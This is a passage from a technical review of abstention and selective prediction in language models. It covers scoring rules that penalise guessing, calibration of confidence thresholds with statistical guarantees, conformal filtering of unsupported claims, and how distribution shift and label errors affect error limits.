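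The target calibration errors on MedicalQA are hard to interpret. The models got only 17% to 23% of these questions right, so they often could not meet strict targets. When a system gave no answers, Phillips and colleagues used the error rate it would have had if it had answered everything. Gemma's target calibration error is 0.657 for six of the seven scores they tested, which reflects refusals rather than wrong answers.

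### Tests that reward guessing

In the methods described so far, a separate program decides which answers to accept. A model can also abstain on its own by replying "I don't know", if its training has given it a reason to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers mostly give models a reason to guess instead.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors begin when a model learns to predict text. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text poorly.

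Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare models on tests that mostly give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always scores better on average. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

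Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right:

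| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −1.00 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, a misprint that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3.) This is Chow's rule in another form. An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 − t points and an error loses 1, so the model should answer when its risk of error is below 1 − t.

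### What happens when the question states the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They first compared two OpenAI models without mentioning any scoring rule:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
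| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 79% |

The o4-mini model was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy when allowed to abstain came from declining to guess. It was still far from reliable, since more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

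They then tried a simple method for reducing errors on four stronger models. The model answers twice and checks whether its answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and otherwise abstains.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with agreement check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
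| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who used the penalty would adopt it. Applying the penalty matters more here than telling the models about it. When the evaluators subtracted a point per error without telling the models, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule did help models that had no check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

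Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the models were instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident.

### Whether better incentives are enough

These experiments show that scoring rules can change which method looks best, but they don't establish how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues (2025) name both a lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate them empirically. Training experiments give more direct evidence that rewards matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models earned a partial reward for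 saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models, and changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between avoiding wrong answers and maintaining accuracy.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an incentive to abstain also does little for a model that misjudges its chances of being right. In the test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was 98% confident but right only 82% of the time. If a model with that accuracy were 98% confident about every question, it would answer all of them at a threshold of 0.9. Its average score would be 0.82 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.80, even though it followed the rule correctly given its confidence.

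A model can abstain more often without following a confidence threshold, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* examines in open models. If a model abstains on half the questions at a threshold of 10%, for example, it is following the threshold only if it had less than a 10% chance of being right on each question it skipped. An evaluator can check this by varying the threshold and seeing whether the model gives all the answers that clear it and no others.

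The penalty also has to suit the test. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the right option from multiple-choice questions, then offers 4 points for a right answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. Guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 11%, 20% or 33%, respectively. A model that gives each of three remaining options a one-in-three chance of being right should therefore guess under the first two penalties. Its error is assuming that the list contains the right answer, and a small penalty does not correct that.

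Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so some tests penalize errors without telling the system. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It subtracts 4 points per error, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 80%. The systems receive only the question, so the test measures how readily they abstain by default, not how well they adapt to a stated rule.

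Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual knowledge test from October 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 out of 100 and an accuracy of 79%, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and has a selective risk of about 13%.

The same leaderboard reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for selective risk. It divides wrong answers by all responses that weren't right, including refusals. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 57%, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%. Suppose a small model gets 5 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and declines the other 87. Its hallucination rate is 8/95, or 8%, but 8 of the 13 answers it gives are wrong, which is a selective risk of 62%.

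## Setting a limit on the error rate among accepted answers

A developer who wants at most 15% of a system's accepted answers to be wrong could check a sample of answers and pick the loosest threshold that meets this limit on the sample. That threshold will often fail on new questions because it was chosen to fit the sample, so the developer has to leave a margin for chance. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tried the method without a margin on two models and two collections of questions. They randomly split the data 100 times into one part for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. The error rate on the test part was above 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits.

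### From checked answers to a threshold

The developer needs labelled examples, which are questions with the model's answers, their uncertainty scores and right-or-wrong verdicts. They must not have been used to train the model or the score. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Choose a limit α on the selective risk, and a permitted chance δ that the procedure will pick a threshold that breaks the limit.
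2. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the verdicts.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted answers n and the errors k among them, and compute an upper bound b on the selective risk.
4. Correct the bounds for having tried several thresholds.
5. Keep the threshold with the most coverage among those whose bound is no higher than α. If there are none, abstain on every question.

The bound in step 3 is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of exactly δ:

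Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. If there are no errors, only one term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ. For a single threshold fixed in advance and a δ of 5%, these are the smallest numbers of accepted answers that support a limit:

| Errors among the accepted answers | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 1% limit |
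|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

If the true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The 95% confidence describes the procedure, meaning that of all the developers who use it to test a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, at most 5% will wrongly approve that threshold.

A sample of 59 is the minimum. A system with a true error rate of 3% meets the 5% limit but has only a 17% chance of getting 59 answers right in a row. With 400 accepted answers, the developer can allow up to 12 errors, and the same system would pass more than half the time.

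### Correcting for several thresholds

The more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely it is that a bad one will look good by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, δ is 0.25% for each, and the minimum numbers of error-free answers rise from 59 to 117 and from 299 to 597.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed sequence testing, which is usually less conservative. The developer starts with the strictest threshold and tests it using the full δ. If it passes, the developer loosens the threshold by one step and tests again, stopping at the first failure. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same procedure to decide how long a list of recommendations can be. The developer doesn't need to correct for repeated testing because a bad threshold can be approved only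 if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled answers, a limit of 5% and a δ of 5%, and tries three thresholds:

| Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, full δ | Upper bound, δ divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 700 | 42 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 8.2% |

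With the Bonferroni correction, no threshold passes, so the system answers nothing. With fixed sequence testing, the first two thresholds pass, so the system answers 40% of the questions.

Without the correction, the error rate can exceed the limit more often than δ allows. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, the standard method aims for an error rate of at most 10% with a δ of 5%. On school science questions, the error rate was above 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, depending on the model. The paper attributes this to having only about 586 labelled questions. But the method also picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without a correction, and measuring errors on another 586 questions adds chance variation.

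### The ImageNet result

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search to find the thresholds for their image classifiers. The search tests the middle threshold, moves to a looser one if the bound on the error rate is below the limit or a stricter one if it isn't, and repeats. With 25,000 labelled images this takes 15 tests, so each test gets a fifteenth of δ. Strictly speaking, this correction is too small, because the result of each test determines which threshold is tested next, while the bound is derived for a threshold chosen without using those results.

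The published thresholds still held up well. These are results for a 50-layer network on about 25,000 further ImageNet photographs, with a δ of 0.1%:

| Task | Limit | Error rate on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 | 1% | 0.85% | 38% |
| Top-5 | 2% | 1.89% | 59% |
| Top-5 | 5% | 4.64% | 88% |
| Top-1 | 2% | 1.64% | 26% |
| Top-1 | 5% | 4.74% | 49% |

The error rates are close to the limits because the labelled set was so large. Studies of language models usually have hundreds or a few thousand labelled answers, so they need wider margins and lose more coverage.

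### Two methods from 2026

Two recent methods try to recover some of that coverage by using a weaker guarantee. Both keep a running total that rises by 1 − α for each accepted error and falls by α for each accepted right answer, where α is the limit on the error rate. The total is zero or less exactly when the error rate among accepted answers is within the limit. With a limit of 15%, for example, 3 errors and 17 right answers give 3 × 0.85 − 17 × 0.15 = 0.

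The total can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, but conformal risk control, a standard method for limiting an average loss, relies on a loss that moves in only one direction. Lin and Dong therefore also require the total to stay low enough at every stricter threshold. They assume that the labelled and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution. Their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the labelled set grows but may not hold for a labelled set of any particular size.

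They tested the method, published in August 2026, on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a 15% limit:

| Questions | Method | Error rate | Coverage | Divisions over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | No margin for chance | 16.6% | 55.8% | 67% |
| | Exact binomial bound | 12.6% | 35.4% | 3% |
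| | Asymptotic method | 14.5% | 42.6% | 14% |
| MedMCQA | No margin for chance | 17.0% | 62.0% | 72% |
| | Exact binomial bound | 11.9% | 47.8% | 2% |
| | Asymptotic method | 13.9% | 55.3% | 9% |

With the asymptotic method, a model answers about seven more questions in every hundred than with the exact bound, but its error rate exceeds the limit several times as often. With 100 labelled answers, the error rate exceeded the limit in 26% of the divisions on CoQA, averaged over the two models, compared with 12% with 1,500.

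Unless several answers tied for the best score, the rule as printed would make the system abstain on everything, so it can't have produced these figures. With 1,000 labelled answers, the rule requires the total divided by 1,000 to be at or below −0.00085 from the first answer onwards, but a single right answer brings it only to −0.00015. The results presumably come from a modified version of the rule.

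Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, want a guarantee that holds for finite samples. They first show that an earlier method with the same lead author does not provide one. That method takes the loosest threshold at which the running total is low enough, even if the total was too high at stricter thresholds. For a simple invented distribution, 25 labelled answers and a limit of 20%, they calculate that the method's exact error rate is 20.8%, slightly above the limit it was supposed to guarantee.

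Their replacement uses separate sets of labelled answers for two tasks. One set is used to find a safe starting threshold, called an anchor, and to measure its reserve:

reserve = coverage × (limit − error rate)

An anchor that answers 60% of questions with 5% errors has a reserve of 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.09 under a 20% limit. The other set can then be used to loosen the threshold, but only by a fixed number of answers, small enough that the reserve covers the added errors even if all the additional answers are wrong. In one experiment, a certified reserve of about 0.08 allowed the threshold to move past up to 279 of 2,738 labelled answers.

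The method assumes independent draws from one distribution. With 95% confidence in the anchor, the guarantee is that the error rate stays within the limit on average over the possible second sets. A developer who happens to draw an unlucky second set can still end up with a threshold that breaks the limit. These are the results for Qwen2.5 32B with a limit of 20%:

| Questions | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
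|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4.7% | 99.9% | 4.7% |
| TriviaQA | 39.0% | 39.0% | 10.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, the method discarded more than a fifth of the answers, even though the model could have answered every question and stayed within the error limit. Much of this loss comes from choosing the anchor with the largest reserve. When Wang and colleagues chose the loosest anchor that passed, coverage rose to almost 100% on CommonsenseQA and to 53% on TriviaQA.

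They also report that versions of Learn then Test had higher coverage in 51 of 60 comparisons, with three ties. Learn then Test's guarantee is also more useful to a developer who calibrates once, because it covers the threshold they use. The new method's contribution so far is mainly theoretical.

### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

Abstaining on a whole biography because of one doubtful date wastes everything else in it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest:

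1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five other sampled answers.
3. For each labelled answer, the developer records the highest score of any wrong claim. A threshold above that value would have removed every error.
4. The developer sorts the n recorded values and takes the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
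5. In new answers, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

Suppose nine labelled answers have recorded values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. The threshold is the eighth value, 0.60. The value for a new answer is unknown, but if its question resembles the labelled ones, the value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is among the lowest eight, in which case deleting claims with scores up to 0.60 removes all the answer's errors. Methods that use a new example's rank among labelled ones in this way are called conformal.

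The limit applies to answers that contain any error, which is much stricter than a limit on the share of wrong claims. It also holds only on average over possible labelled sets. In experiments with about 25 labelled answers, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across different splits of the data.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each of three collections by hand. About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors before filtering. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and prize nominations but kept the description of his career. Removing about a quarter of the claims from answers to real Google searches raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, as did removing about a tenth of the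 claims from answers to mathematics problems.

The definition of an error also has a weakness that shows up in mathematics. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the method counts an output as factual if each remaining claim, taken separately, follows from the truth. A filtered solution could therefore count as factual even if it keeps its fourth step but loses the third, which the fourth depends on.

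### How much of the text survives

In later tests with stricter targets, filtering kept much less of the text. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied filtering to systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported. Filtered answers met or nearly met a 90% target, but kept only 20% to 60% of the claims. With a 95% target, filtering kept 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers with no text.

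Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested systems in which the model itself decides when to search again. They used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B, with a 95% target:

| Model | Questions | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
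| | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

The last column falls below 95% in several rows, yet the guarantee holds, because an empty answer contains no errors and counts as a success:

share of successes = share of empty answers + share of other answers × share of those that are fully supported

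For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, this comes to 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89, or about 98%. Among only the answers that contain text, about one in nine has an unsupported claim. The guarantee therefore differs from a limit on selective risk, which is measured only over the answers the system gives.

Some of the text is lost because the labelled sets are small. Rehman and Yeh set each threshold with 30 labelled answers. For a 95% target, the rule ranks the 30 values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, which is the highest. A single unsupported claim with a very high score can therefore set the threshold for every future answer. With several hundred labelled answers, the rule could exclude the most extreme few percent.

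### When the questions change

All of these limits are averages over the questions a system receives. The group of 200 answers described earlier had an error rate of 20%, with 5% on familiar subjects and 35% on obscure ones. A system that accepts all such answers meets a 20% limit when half the questions are about familiar subjects. If questions about obscure subjects later make up 80% of the total, the error rate rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29%, even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

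*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports the same problem. When the mix of easy and hard questions differed between the labelled set and the test set, a single threshold let the error rate among accepted answers exceed the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

The paper's remedy is to set a threshold for each group and require all of them to meet the limit at once. Without a change in the mix, this method had no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, but it reduced coverage:

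| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 85% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 8% |

Group thresholds protect against changes in the mix of known groups if each group has enough labelled answers, but not against kinds of question missing from the labelled set. No method can guarantee a limit for every individual question without further assumptions. A new prompt or an updated model can change the scores and the errors. The safe response is to label new answers and set the threshold again, which restored the guarantee after a change of prompt in the same study.

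### When the labels are wrong

A limit covers only what the correctness function counts as an error. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 60 of them wrong, and an LLM judge misses a quarter of the errors. The judge finds 45, so the error rate appears to be 4.5% when it is really 6%. More labels from the same judge would make the developer more confident in the wrong number. A marking program that rejects right answers because of their wording makes the error rate look too high, so the system abstains more than it needs to. Lin and Dong used word overlap to mark the CoQA answers, so their 15% limit applies to the share of answers that overlap too little with the reference.

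Mohri and Hashimoto state this condition. Their guarantee works with any definition of support, whether experts, crowd workers or a program judge it. They labelled the answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier crowd workers' labels, and they counted subjective statements as acceptable. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, each model checked the claims it had written. If a model misread something in the same way when writing and checking a claim, the resulting error would not be counted, so the 95% target would not cover it.

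### What a poor score costs

None of the proofs require a good uncertainty score. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions and its score is a random number. Every threshold then has a selective risk of about 20%. With a 5% limit, the procedure will nearly always reject every threshold, so the system will meet the limit by answering nothing.

Real scores fall between this case and a perfect ordering. For Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, Lin and Dong compared semantic entropy (AUROC 0.691) with a score that weights some words more than others (AUROC 0.735). Under the 15% limit, the weighted score raised coverage from 39% to 43%, and the error rate was about 14.5% with both.

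A model and score may also be unable to meet a strict limit. When Lin and Dong lowered the limit to 5%, average coverage fell to about 12% on CoQA and 10% on MedMCQA. No threshold passed in 16% of the CoQA divisions and 22% of the MedMCQA divisions.
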